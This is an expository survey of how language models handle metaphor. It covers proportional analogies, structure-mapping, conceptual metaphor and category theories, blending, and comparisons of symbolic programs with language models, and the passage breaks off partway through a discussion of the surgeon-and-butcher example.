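# Metaphor comprehension in language models: mapping, blending, and telling sense from nonsense

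## Metaphors, proportional analogies and nonsense

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. "She has a heart of gold" describes a person's character in terms of a precious metal. The sentence is literally false, but English speakers immediately understand it as praise for her kindness. "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy" is also a comparison, but it is literally true because each city is the capital of its country. "A chair is a syllogism" has the same grammar as the metaphor "time is a thief", but most people can't make sense of it.

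Research on metaphor in language models, the programs that underlie chatbots, studies how they handle sentences like these. A person who understands metaphor can interpret the golden heart and recognize that linking the chair to wisdom is nonsense. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can do both, and about how relevant its success with capitals and countries is to that question.

### Basic terms

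A metaphor describes one thing, called the target, in terms of another, called the source (Flusberg and Matlock, 2026, *Metaphor*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Psychologists often call these the topic and the vehicle. In "she has a heart of gold", the target is her character and the source is gold. Each belongs to a domain, a body of connected knowledge about one kind of thing, such as human character or metals. Some theorists think people understand a metaphor through mapping, which pairs elements and relations of the source with those of the target. Others think people understand it through blending, which combines parts of both domains into a new mental scene.

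A metaphor is conventional if its figurative sense is already part of the language, and novel if the hearer is meeting it for the first time. Aptness is how well the source captures important features of the target. "My job is a jail" is apt for many jobs, but the reversed form, "a jail is my job", is rarely apt.

Metaphor is hard to distinguish from nonsense because both can be literally absurd. The philosopher Max Black (1977), in *More about metaphor*, held that absurdity and falsity are essential to metaphor, and that without them a statement is merely literal. But he also thought that coupling two nouns at random does not reliably produce a metaphor. His example of a failure was "A chair is a syllogism", provided that nobody has built a special context for it. Such a context is not hard to build. If a logic teacher had spent an hour comparing arguments to furniture, with premises as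 legs and the conclusion as the seat, her students would easily follow the sentence.

Two terms are therefore necessary, "anomalous" and "nonsense". An anomalous sentence is grammatical, but its words do not fit together in meaning, though some context may rescue it. According to Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024) in *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?*, metaphors and anomalies may both bring distant concepts together, but in an anomaly the concepts share no obvious properties. Nonsense is a stricter label for a phrase or sentence for which people find no reasonable interpretation even with a helpful context. Black's chair example is anomalous, but the logic lesson suggests that it is not nonsense.

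A proportional analogy has four stated terms, A is to B as C is to D, abbreviated A:B::C:D. It is valid if the relation between A and B is like the relation between C and D, whether or not the things themselves are alike. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) gives the example traffic:street::water:riverbed. Traffic does not resemble water much, but it flows over a street as water flows over a riverbed. Turney calls this a far analogy and mason:stone::carpenter:wood a near one, since masons do resemble carpenters. A far analogy can also be figurative, as in "answer is to riddle what key is to lock", which is both a proportional analogy and a metaphor. The contrast between "heart of gold" and "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy" therefore combines two separate differences, how much the wording spells out and whether it is figurative.

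A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in their context. Given the opening "she has a heart of", a model trained on English text will put much of the probability on "gold", some on "stone" and next to none on "Tuesday". (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) Multiplying the successive probabilities gives a probability for a whole sentence:

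P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

*Large Language Models* (Mitchell, 2024) explains that developers train most such models to predict the next token in a very large body of text, though they trained the early model BERT to fill in tokens hidden within the text. Nobody labels the text as true, figurative or senseless. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, further training on requests paired with suitable replies, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. An investigator can therefore examine a model by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence or by asking it about the sentence, and the results may differ.

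### A scale of difficulty from 2023

In the magazine article *Why Do We Need Neuro-Symbolic AI to Model Pragmatic Analogies?*, Wijesiriwardene, Sheth and colleagues (2023) claim that metaphor is a harder test than the four-term analogy. They arrange analogies on four levels, according to how complex they are and how much knowledge from outside the text they require.

| Level | What the comparison involves | Example |
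|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Four terms joined by a matching relation | Paris : France :: Rome : Italy |
| Syntactic | Sentences with the same grammatical pattern | "A cat meowed at me" and "A dog barked at my brother" |
| Semantic | A metaphor, mostly in a single statement | "She has a heart of gold" |
| Pragmatic | Passages of several sentences that develop both domains, with a purpose such as teaching | The Trojan horse and an e-mail attachment that carries malware |

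They argue that language models handle the lexical and syntactic levels fairly well, because the training text contains the necessary regularities, but fall short on the semantic and pragmatic levels. They also make three claims about metaphor. The first is that the elements of a metaphor are far apart when taken literally, as an organ and a metal are. The second is that the two domains are "blended rather than mapped". The third is that models cannot tell meaningful assertions from nonsense, which casts doubt on whether they can deal with metaphor at all.

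Wijesiriwardene and colleagues propose joining language models to stores of explicit knowledge as a remedy, and they discuss metaphor in only two paragraphs. They support their claims about blending and nonsense by citing earlier publications, not by reporting new experiments, and they were writing about the models of 2023. Their position still deserves testing, because the inference in the last claim is a good one. If a model accepts any grammatical string as meaningful, its acceptance of a metaphor is no evidence that it has understood anything. Whether models do accept any grammatical string is an empirical question.

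Psychologists usually define analogy as mapping one set of relations onto another, so it is odd to make metaphor a level on a scale of analogies and then say that its domains are not mapped. Black thought that every metaphor mediates an analogy, and Boisson and colleagues treat metaphors as a kind of analogy. The scale's levels also do not line up neatly with difficulty. One of the article's lexical examples is Caricature : Drawing :: Limerick : ?, where the answer is presumably "poem" and the relation is something like "witty version of". Wijesiriwardene and colleagues concede that models find unusual relations of this sort hard, and it is not obvious that the metaphor "a heart of gold" is harder.

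Measurements from the same year gave the scale some support. *ANALOGICAL* (2023), a set of tests that Wijesiriwardene built with an overlapping group of colleagues, covered an earlier version of the taxonomy, and six of the eight language models tested did poorly at the level labelled metaphor. But the items at that level paired sentences with whole paragraphs, so a model could fail because it handles long passages badly. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a three-word phrase.

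### Why the metaphor should be harder

Trying to turn a metaphor into a proportional analogy gives a better argument that metaphor is difficult. Aristotle's example is an easy one: old age is to life as evening is to day. Without the last term, the analogy becomes "old age is the evening of life". Ichien and Holyoak (2026), in *Beyond Analogy*, used this method to make metaphors that match analogies exactly. Each has the form "A is the C of B", and the hearer must supply D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor*, in its account of Aristotle, compares understanding such a metaphor to solving an equation. The hearer knows three terms and the relation between two of them, and can infer the missing term.

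"Heart of gold" looks like "evening of life" but is built differently. "Evening" is the source and "life" is the target's domain. In "heart of gold" the word before "of" belongs to the target and the word after it is the source, and "of" means "made of", as in "ring of gold". That leaves gold as the only one of the four terms that the phrase supplies in usable form. "Heart" has to become "character" before the comparison can start. The two remaining terms are absent, and so is the relation. Several ways of supplying them work:

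| Four-term version | Relation supplied | What it says about her |
|---|---|---|
| her character : most characters :: gold : most metals | is worth more than | She is a better person than most |
| her character : malice :: gold : dross | is free of | No meanness is mixed in with her kindness |
| her character : hardship :: gold : damp air | does not corrode in | Her kindness lasts |

This is one equation with several unknowns, whereas Aristotle's figure has only one. Rewriting the metaphor as an analogy also gets the order of events backwards. Turney rewrote a number of everyday metaphors as four-term analogies, and "he shot down all of my arguments" became aircraft:shoot_down::argument:refute. The word "refute" is not in the sentence, so whoever writes it down has already understood the metaphor. The analogy therefore records the result of interpretation and cannot be its starting point.

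Proportional analogy questions supply the terms and have an answer key. A typical question from the old SAT, the American college entrance test, gives mason:stone and five further pairs, of which only carpenter:wood is correct. Very simple methods can solve such questions. Turney's program, which was not a language model in the modern sense, searched a corpus of some 50 billion words for short phrases joining the two words of a pair. It turned the counts into a list of numbers for each pair, smoothed them, and chose the answer whose list pointed in the direction closest to that of the question. It scored 56% on 374 questions, compared with 20% for guessing and an average of about 57% for college-bound students. Phrase counts were therefore enough to roughly match the average college-bound student two decades ago, which supports what Wijesiriwardene and colleagues say about the lexical level.

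A metaphor can't be marked against a single correct answer. Boisson and colleagues rebuild "his editing style was a chainsaw" as "his editing style was to the text what a chainsaw is to a forest", and note that "forest" is not the only possible choice. *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts* (2024) asked models to supply such missing terms, and people had to judge the suggestions by hand. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explained Romeo's "Juliet is the sun" by saying that she is the warmth of his world, that his day begins with her, "and so on". He thought the "and so on" was part of the explanation, and that someone who could offer no such explanation did not know what the words meant. Although the list of good readings is open, some readings are still wrong. "She has a heart of gold" does not mean that she is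 rich, or that she is cold and heavy like gold.

That last example also shows the difficulty of a partial match. Rome is the capital of Italy in the same sense that Paris is the capital of France, so there is nothing to discard. Gold is precious, pure, yellow, dense, soft and a good conductor of electricity, and to understand "heart of gold" the hearer must keep the worth and the purity and drop the rest. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) explain in *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies* that people prefer analogies with a one-to-one correspondence between the elements of the two domains. This is a principle of structure-mapping, the theory that analogy consists in aligning shared relations. Some metaphors have hardly any relations to align. Gentner and Kurtz mention "the road is a silvery ribbon", which depends on how the two things look. "Heart of gold" lies in between, because preciousness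 is a property of gold that becomes a relation only if one restates "precious" as "worth more than other metals", as in the first line of the table above.

Rearranging the terms of a metaphor can also change its meaning or leave it with little meaning at all. A proportional analogy can remain valid when rearranged, as when "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy" becomes "France is to Paris as Italy is to Rome". By contrast, Boisson and colleagues note that calling an acrobat a hippopotamus implies that she is clumsy, while calling a hippopotamus an acrobat implies that it is graceful. Wolff and Gentner (2000) found "a rumor is a virus" clear but "a virus is a rumor" pointless. Ichien and Holyoak give an example using Aristotle's terms. "Day is to evening as life is to old age" is a valid analogy, but "day is the life of evening" conveys almost nothing. In their experiments, a valid analogy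 was necessary but not sufficient for a good metaphor. Some measures of how close two words are in meaning give the same figure in either order, so a program that relied on one of them could not tell the clumsy acrobat from the graceful hippopotamus. A language model takes word order into account and may be able to draw the distinction, but it has to use more than closeness in meaning to do so.

In English, "heart" already stands for feeling and character ("heartless", "have a heart"), so "heart of gold" contains one figure of speech inside another. The hearer must know the convention behind the inner one. Replacing the heart with another organ makes the sentence strange in most contexts, although "she has a kidney of gold" might work for a woman who donated a kidney to a stranger.

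A metaphor leaves out more than a proportional analogy does, and the missing parts have to come from general knowledge about the metaphor's two domains. This does not prove that a system trained on text must fail, since people have written a great deal about gold and about character. Analysing the phrase cannot settle how much of that knowledge a model can apply to a given sentence.

### The objection from stock phrases

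"Heart of gold" is a poor example for the purpose because English speakers have used it for centuries. A dictionary of idioms explains it, and a model trained on thousands of uses of the phrase, often next to words like "kind" and "generous", can produce the right gloss without connecting metals and character. So can a person. Turney reports the view of the psychologist Dedre Gentner and her colleagues that people work out novel metaphors by analogy and recall conventional ones from memory. Reading times fit this view reasonably well. Glucksberg and Haught (2006) cite Brian Bowdle and Gentner's finding that readers took longer over novel metaphors than over conventional ones, but also cite an earlier study as a reason for caution.

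Black did not count dead metaphors as metaphors at all, just as he would not count a corpse as a special case of a person, and he doubted that "falling in love" had ever been a metaphor. He proposed instead to call metaphors extinct, dormant or active. "Heart of gold" is probably dormant, because hardly anyone notices the metal but a poet could draw attention to it by having the heart melted down and sold.

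Ordinary test sets have the same problem. *Finding Challenging Metaphors that Confuse Pretrained Language Models* (2024) drew on a standard corpus of English metaphors and found that most of them had little effect on models' performance on various language tasks, since many were simple or conventional. Performance dropped markedly on sentences containing metaphors whose sense a given model confused. An average score over a corpus full of stock phrases will therefore overstate how well a model handles metaphor.

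The same objection applies to proportional analogies. "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy" is a stock example too, and Wijesiriwardene and colleagues attribute the models' success with capitals to the presence of such facts in the training data. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a similar dispute about analogies in general. One team found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did quite well on a battery of analogy problems. Another team gave GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 similar problems that were not in the training data, and both did substantially worse than people. Those models are long out of date, but the result still matters for test design, because comparing a familiar analogy with a familiar metaphor tests memory in both cases.

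A harder test pairs a metaphor that the model cannot have encountered before with a senseless sentence that differs from it as little as possible. Psychologists already build their materials this way. One set that Boisson and colleagues use contains 120 triples, and the three sentences in each triple end in the same word. For example, "these marks are bruises" is literal, "failures are bruises" is metaphorical and "bottles are bruises" is anomalous. The opening words are about equally common, so a model cannot separate the sentences by word frequency alone.

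An invented pair shows what the comparison requires:

- His politeness was a rented tuxedo.
- His longitude was a rented tuxedo.

Most readers will gather that the man's manners were for show, that they weren't really his and that he would give them up after the party. They will gather nothing from the sentence about his longitude, although it has the same grammar and the same metaphorical source, and both sentences are literally absurd. A judge who accepts every odd sentence as poetry will be wrong about longitude, and one who rejects everything literally false will be wrong about politeness, so the two answers are informative only when taken together.

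Even this pair has a flaw. Writers mention tuxedos alongside politeness more often than alongside longitude, so a program that only tracked which words occur together could choose correctly. "His cufflink was a rented tuxedo" would fix this, because cufflinks are mentioned with tuxedos more often than politeness is, yet the sentence is still hard to interpret. Whether it is nonsense or only anomalous depends on whether people can make sense of it when given a story as context. For example, a story about a man who could afford one cufflink and nothing else might give it a meaning.

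## Theories of metaphor as a mapping between domains

In the *Poetics*, Aristotle described how to make a metaphor from a proportional analogy, in which A is to B as C is to D. The poet replaces A with C and adds B. Old age is to life as evening is to day, so a poet can call old age "the evening of life" or, in the other direction, call evening "the old age of the day." Aristotle noted that this works even when the language lacks one of the four words. Greek had a verb for scattering seed but none for what the sun does with its light, so a poet could write that the sun was sowing its flame.

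The recipe is more useful to a writer than to a hearer. It doesn't show how to find the relation that the two pairs share, and it produces bad metaphors as readily as good ones. For example, the same steps turn a valid analogy into the empty "day is the life of evening." Later theories of mapping try to explain how people find the relation and decide what to leave out.

### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

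Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposes that people represent their knowledge of a domain as objects, attributes and relations. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]. To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the source with those of the target, drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations.

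People carry over only some relations from one domain to the other. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system will conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, not that it is hotter. Gentner explains this by what she calls systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on one another. If a planet outweighed the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature has no part in that system, so people don't carry it over.

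Gentner thinks most metaphors are analogies of this kind. For example, the poet A. E. Housman said he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. His remark pairs the poet with the terrier and poetry with the rat, although poetry does not resemble a rat. Gentner and Clement later defended this account against three rival theories, including Andrew Ortony's theory that a metaphor picks out features more prominent in the source than in the target.

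Gentner allows exceptions in which a metaphor conveys an attribute rather than a relation. "She's a giraffe," for example, conveys a single striking attribute, height. "Heart of gold," the stock example of a difficult metaphor, is probably another exception, so her theory of relations fits it poorly. "Gold is worth more than most metals" describes an attribute in her terms, although it looks like a relation, because she treats a comparison between a thing and the standard for its class as an attribute, just as "large" describes a star relative to other stars.

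### A novel metaphor, step by step

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) presents a computer program that implements the theory. The program takes two descriptions in this notation and works out how they match. "His politeness was a rented tuxedo" is a good test case, if someone first writes down some of what people know about rented clothes and dinner guests.

The source is a customer who hires a tuxedo for a party:

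- s1: DISPLAY(customer, tuxedo)
- s2: IMPRESS(customer, guests)
- s3: CAUSE[s1, s2]
- s4: LEAVE(customer, guests)
- s5: GIVE-UP(customer, tuxedo)
- s6: CAUSE[s4, s5]
- s7: BLACK(tuxedo)

The target is a man who is polite at dinner:

- t1: DISPLAY(hosts, paintings)
- t2: DISPLAY(man, politeness)
- t3: IMPRESS(man, hosts)
- t4: CAUSE[t2, t3]
- t5: LEAVE(man, hosts)

The program first proposes local matches, pairing two relations only if they are identical. So s1 can match either t1 or t2, s2 can match t3, s3 can match t4, and s4 can match t5. CAUSE also appears in s6 and t4, but that match fails because the statements inside do not correspond. Leaving the guests is not the same relation as displaying politeness.

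Next the program combines the local matches into larger, consistent mappings. Each object may have only one partner, and when two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. Gentner and Forbus (2025) still treat these two constraints as basic to the theory. Matching s1 with t1 would pair the customer with the hosts and the tuxedo with their paintings, but all the other matches pair the customer with the man. That leaves two possible mappings, one containing only s1 and t1 and the other containing four pairs of statements. The larger mapping pairs the customer with the man, the tuxedo with his politeness, and the guests with his hosts.

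The program then chooses between them by score. Matches that belong to a larger connected structure count for more, so the mapping that includes CAUSE scores much higher. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, give the program's scores for the solar system and the atom. Of the three mappings it built, the best paired the sun with the nucleus and scored 6.03, while the worst equated the sun's mass with the electron's and scored 1.87.

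The last step is to carry over inferences. Statements s5 and s6 have no counterpart in the target, but every object in them has a partner. The program therefore adds GIVE-UP(man, politeness) to the target, with LEAVE(man, hosts) as its cause. This means that the man will stop being polite once he has left his hosts, which is much of what the metaphor means. The program discards the tuxedo's colour. The suggestion that the politeness was never his own is harder to derive, because it would need a statement like OWN(shop, tuxedo), and nothing at the dinner corresponds to the shop.

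The example also shows how much of the work is done before the program starts. The program does not discover that politeness can be displayed. DISPLAY is in both lists because the person who wrote them already understood the metaphor. Falkenhainer and colleagues let the program match functions that are not identical, such as pressure and temperature, so that it can compare the flow of water with the flow of heat, but they still require relations to be identical. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter (1992) made the engine's reliance on ready-made descriptions their main complaint. In their view, finding the right description of each situation is the hard part of making an analogy, and people revise the descriptions while they compare. The theory can still account for which match people choose despite this complaint, but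 it does not fully explain how they get from a sentence to a match.

### Conceptual metaphor theory

In *Metaphors We Live By*, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson (1980) looked at families of expressions instead of single sentences. People say that a relationship is at a crossroads, that it has hit a dead end, or that a couple must go their separate ways. Lakoff and Johnson argue that all of these come from one mapping in the speaker's mind, which they write in capitals as LOVE IS A JOURNEY. Its fixed correspondences pair the lovers with travellers, the relationship with their vehicle, their common goals with the destination, and their difficulties with obstacles on the road. Speakers can use the mapping without ever saying "love is a journey".

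Lakoff later added the invariance principle to limit what such a mapping can transfer. Under this principle, the mapping preserves the basic spatial and physical layout of the source, such as paths, containers and forces, but only as far as the structure of the target permits. For example, "she gave him a kick" describes an action as an object that passes from one person to another. Someone who receives an object normally has it afterwards, but the mapping does not transfer this part of the source, because the target is a kick and kicks do not last.

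Gentner holds that a hearer computes the mapping on the spot from two bodies of knowledge, while Lakoff and Johnson hold that the hearer applies a mapping already stored in long-term memory. On Gentner's account, a hearer new to the expression "we're at a crossroads" would have to align roads with relationships. Lakoff and Johnson would say the hearer already has that alignment and only has to find the place of the crossroads in it. The rented tuxedo could also extend a stored mapping, since English speakers already talk of cloaking their intentions and putting on airs. Gentner's account better suits a metaphor from an unfamiliar pair of domains.

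Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* that nobody can observe conceptual metaphors, so they use groups of expressions as evidence. For example, when people say that taxes "burden" the middle class or that it has to "carry" too much of them, both verbs point to a mapping from carrying a load to paying taxes. The researchers used a language model to help group such expressions in political podcasts and found, for example, that left-leaning shows tended to treat media stories as weapons. These groups are useful evidence about how people talk but weaker evidence about how they understand metaphors, because the expressions that lead a researcher to posit a mapping cannot also prove that hearers use it.

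Leto and colleagues also note that the theory offers no systematic way to decide whether a word is metaphorical in its context, so they adopted a working rule for verbs. A verb counts as metaphorical if it goes beyond its original meaning without referring directly to a physical action. Their language model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached an F1 score of about 82 on an established collection of labelled sentences, where random guessing scored 54. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of metaphors found. The model scored 64 on previously unlabelled tweets about immigration, though that trial used only a hundred examples.

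### Metaphors as category statements

Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar (1990), in *Understanding Metaphorical Comparisons*, argued that simple metaphors are statements of category membership rather than comparisons. On their view, "my lawyer is a shark" can be taken at face value, as placing the lawyer in a category. The category has no name of its own, so speakers borrow the name of its best-known member. "Shark" refers both to the fish and to the class of vicious, aggressive creatures that the fish typifies. The lawyer inherits the properties of that class, but not the fish's fins or gills.

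One argument for this view is grammatical. A literal comparison becomes false when "like" is removed, since copper is like tin but is not tin. "My lawyer is like a shark" can become "my lawyer is a shark" and still make sense, as one would expect if the sentence places the lawyer in a category. The view also explains why reversing a metaphor disrupts its meaning so much. "My shark is a lawyer" would place the fish in whatever category lawyers typify, which is a different one.

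Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner (2005), in *The Career of Metaphor*, tried to reconcile the comparison and categorization accounts. On their account, the source term of a new metaphor has only a literal sense, so the hearer has to compare the two domains. Repeated comparisons produce an abstraction of what they have in common, which eventually becomes a second sense of the word. The hearer can then treat the metaphor as a category statement. Bowdle and Gentner found that people preferred novel figures with "like" and were more willing to drop the word from conventional ones. They also produced this change in the laboratory, where participants became more willing to accept a source term in a metaphor without "like" after seeing it in several novel similes.

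Glucksberg and Haught answered with new metaphors that work better as category statements than as comparisons. "My lawyer was a well-paid shark" is easy to follow, but "my lawyer was like a well-paid shark" is odd, because real sharks are not paid. They concluded that the choice of form depends on the metaphor's quality, not its age. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because familiar metaphors also tend to be apt. In *On the Impact of Aptness, Conventionality and Familiarity on Metaphor Processing*, Rákosi undertook a statistical meta-analysis because experiments have produced conflicting results on the effects of all three properties and researchers do not agree on how to define or measure them.

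Keith Holyoak and Dušan Stamenković (2018), in *Metaphor Comprehension*, reviewed the evidence for all three theories. They judged categorisation the better account of short metaphors of the form "X is a Y", especially familiar ones, which people usually understand without working through an analogy. They gave analogical reasoning a larger role in novel, complex or literary metaphors, and they doubted that people routinely consult stored conceptual mappings. Most of the experiments used short, isolated sentences, so the evidence for categorisation comes from the kind of metaphor it explains best. The same process probably doesn't explain how people understand both "my lawyer is a shark" and a sonnet that develops a single comparison over fourteen lines.

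### Whether these theories exclude nonsense

Gentner's theory contains an explicit account of failure. She sorts comparisons by how much the source and target share:

| Type of comparison | Attributes in common | Relations in common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another solar system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
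| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

"She's a giraffe" is hard to fit into this classification. The woman and the giraffe share one attribute and no relations worth mentioning, so counting what they share puts a clear metaphor in the bottom row with the coffee sentence. Gentner says that the attributes shared in such metaphors are few but striking, so the number shared cannot be what separates the two sentences. The coffee sentence can also be given some meaning, since the bubbles in a stirred cup revolve around the middle much as planets revolve around the sun.

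The same thing happens with "his longitude was a rented tuxedo", the senseless partner of the sentence about politeness. A man who travels east leaves a town and thereby gives up his longitude:

- LEAVE(man, town)
- GIVE-UP(man, longitude)
- CAUSE[LEAVE(man, town), GIVE-UP(man, longitude)]

These match s4, s5 and s6 exactly. The mapping is one-to-one, the arguments correspond, and a higher-order relation is included, so the structural rules don't exclude the sentence. Carrying over the rest of the source would add that the man displayed his longitude and that this impressed the town, which is absurd, but nothing in the structure shows that it is.

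The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. A theory of metaphor that requires only some shared structure will therefore accept almost any pairing of domains. Requiring a high score for shared structure doesn't solve the problem, because longer descriptions of the domains can raise the score.

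Falkenhainer and colleagues are aware of the gap. They divide the evaluation of an analogy into three parts: its structure, the validity of its inferences given world knowledge, and its relevance to the reasoner's purposes. Their engine scores only the structure. The sentence about longitude fails on the other two, because one of its inferences is ridiculous and the true part, that travellers do not keep their longitude, is too obvious to be worth saying. Distinguishing a metaphor from nonsense therefore depends mostly on the parts of the evaluation that the engine leaves out.

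A bare version of the category view is no stricter, since longitudes and rented tuxedos both belong to the category of things that one gives up when moving on. Glucksberg, Matthew McGlone and Deanna Manfredi (1997) proposed a tighter version in *Property Attribution in Metaphor Comprehension*, in which the target also constrains the interpretation. People already know which differences among lawyers are interesting, such as how aggressive they are, and the source has to supply a value for one of these. Politeness can be sincere or put on, so the hearer can learn something about it from the tuxedo. Longitudes differ only in how far east or west they are, and a tuxedo has no bearing on that. This version handles both sentences correctly, but it depends on knowing which differences matter for every possible target and provides no procedure for working that out.

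In conceptual metaphor theory, a metaphor can make sense without a stored mapping behind it. Lakoff accepts one-off metaphors that rest on a resemblance between two mental images, such as a woman's waist and an hourglass. Checking for a stored mapping is therefore a simple test, but it can't show that a sentence is nonsense. All three theories explain why a good metaphor works better than they explain why a bad sentence doesn't, and each needs general knowledge and a judgment of relevance to explain the bad ones.

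### Symbolic programs and language models compared

Donvito and Lieto used these theories to evaluate artificial systems. Their method, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, rates how closely a system resembles human cognition. They applied it to the Structure-Mapping Engine; CogSketch, which uses the engine to compare drawings; METCL, a logic program that combines the typical properties of two concepts to form a new concept; and language models as a group, mainly OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

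Half of the overall score depends on whether a system implements the mechanisms that the theories describe. Four of these mechanisms come from structure-mapping (one-to-one matching, corresponding arguments, systematicity and carrying over inferences) and two come from the category view (forming a category and selecting its relevant properties). A quarter of the score depends on generality, and the last quarter on how well the system's performance matches people's.

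| System | Mechanisms | Generality | Match with people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| Structure-Mapping Engine | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

The language models come last because Donvito and Lieto credit them with only one of the six mechanisms, the carrying over of inferences. They give the models a zero for systematicity, though they concede that the evidence is unsettled. Systematicity is one of the two most heavily weighted mechanisms, and crediting the models with it would raise their overall score to about 0.47, above METCL but still below the other two systems. The order also depends on how one counts generality. Language models received full marks in all four cognitive areas, but half of the generality score is for sensory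 and motor abilities, where every system got zero. If those abilities count as one area among five, and the three parts of the overall score have equal weight, the language models overtake METCL.

The scores that match people's come mostly from tasks other than metaphor. CogSketch and the engine were tested on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, where their result was equivalent to 55 out of 60, against a median of 44 for the best human age group. The four problems they failed were among the six that people find hardest. The language models were tested on visual patterns in text form, strings of letters, and analogies between stories. Only METCL was rated on metaphors, and 70 judges gave its interpretations an average of 6 out of 10. When GPT-4o classified metaphors without being given examples, adding METCL's interpretations raised its precision from 38% to 55% and its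 recall from 34% to 50%, which gives some support to the remedy that Wijesiriwardene and colleagues propose.

The grid measures how closely a system resembles two psychological theories, and Donvito and Lieto do not present it as a measure of competence. A system can rank high on it and still be unable to process a sentence in ordinary language. The Structure-Mapping Engine cannot process "his politeness was a rented tuxedo" until a person translates it into relations, whereas a language model can take the sentence directly as input.

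## Theories of metaphor as a blend of domains

In 1993 the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner began developing conceptual integration, or blending, a theory of thought that covers metaphor and much else. A mapping runs from source to target, but a blend combines material from both in an imagined scene. The main argument for the theory is that this scene can have properties found in neither the source nor the target.

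### How blending works

Fauconnier and Turner describe thought in terms of mental spaces. A mental space is a small, temporary picture of one situation, which a person builds while thinking or talking. To understand "the committee has kept me in the dark", a hearer does not need everything she knows about vision, only the idea of a person standing in darkness. Grady, Oakley and Coulson (1999), in *Blending and Metaphor*, use this sentence to introduce the four spaces of a typical blend:

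- **Source input:** a person is surrounded by darkness.
- **Target input:** a committee has withheld information from someone.
- **Generic space:** a person has no access to something. This is what the two inputs share.
- **Blended space:** a committee is making someone stay in the dark.

The hearer takes only some of what each input contains, which Fauconnier and Turner call selective projection. Light bulbs, for example, may belong to one input, but the hearer doesn't use them to understand what the sentence says about the committee.

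Three operations build the blend. Composition takes elements from the inputs and may fuse two of them into one, as when the person in the dark and the uninformed person become the same individual. Completion fills gaps in the scene from long-term memory. In elaboration, the hearer imagines how the scene continues, for as long as they like. New content can appear during any of the three.

Blends differ in how much each input contributes to the organization of the scene. Jabłońska-Hood (2019), in *Is blending a godsend or a curse?*, gives the example of two rival chief executives described as boxers. This is a single-scope blend because the boxing match organizes the whole scene. The computer desktop is a double-scope blend because both office work and computer commands help to organize it. Mapping theories can easily explain the boxing example, since its structure is all mapped from the source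 to the target, but they have more trouble with double-scope blends.

Many blends are not metaphors. A philosophy lecturer may say that Kant disagrees with her and doesn't answer her objection, which puts two people from different centuries in one conversation. According to Grady and colleagues, this is figurative but not metaphorical, because the two philosophers remain separate people. In a metaphor, the counterparts fuse, and the hearer must also ignore something obvious about the target. To understand "the ship of state", for example, the hearer must ignore the fact that nations don't float.

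### The surgeon and the butcher

"This surgeon is a butcher" is the standard example in the literature on blending. A plain mapping pairs the butcher with the surgeon, the animal with the patient, the cleaver with the scalpel and the slaughterhouse with the operating room. The sentence means that the surgeon is incompetent, but none of these pairs includes incompetence. The hearer can't have taken it from butchery, since butchers are usually good at their work, or from the ordinary idea of a surgeon.

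Grady and colleagues explain the meaning by what each input contributes to the blend:

| | Surgery | Butchery | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cuts | A surgeon | A butcher | This surgeon, as a butcher |
| Who or what is cut | A patient | An animal | The patient |
| Where | Operating room | Abattoir | Operating room |
| Method | Surgery | Butchery | Butchery |
| Goal | To heal | To kill the animal and strip its flesh from the bones | To heal |

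The insult comes from the last two rows, where the blend combines the surgeon's goal with the butcher's method, which is hopeless for achieving it. Composition puts the butcher in the operating room. In completion, the hearer explains the scene by drawing on the knowledge that someone who cuts people up when he is supposed to be curing them is either incompetent or malicious. Elaboration can make the scene worse, as when Grady and colleagues imagine the butcher packaging the patient's tissue as cold cuts.

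They acknowledge that "butcher" is such a common insult for a clumsy surgeon that hearers may simply know this sense of the word. In that case, the blend explains how the insult arose, not how people understand it today. Their second example is therefore better evidence. Someone watches an apprentice butcher cut meat slowly and timidly and remarks, "He's not a butcher, he's a surgeon." This is also a criticism, but "surgeon" is not an established insult and surgeons are highly skilled, so the hearer has to work out that a surgeon's caution is out of place at a butcher's counter.

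### The reply from mapping theory

A defender of mapping can get the same result without a blended space. Mapping carries over inferences on Gentner's account, so the reasoning about the surgeon might go as follows:

1. A butcher cuts without trying to keep the body alive.
2. So this surgeon cuts without trying to keep the patient alive.
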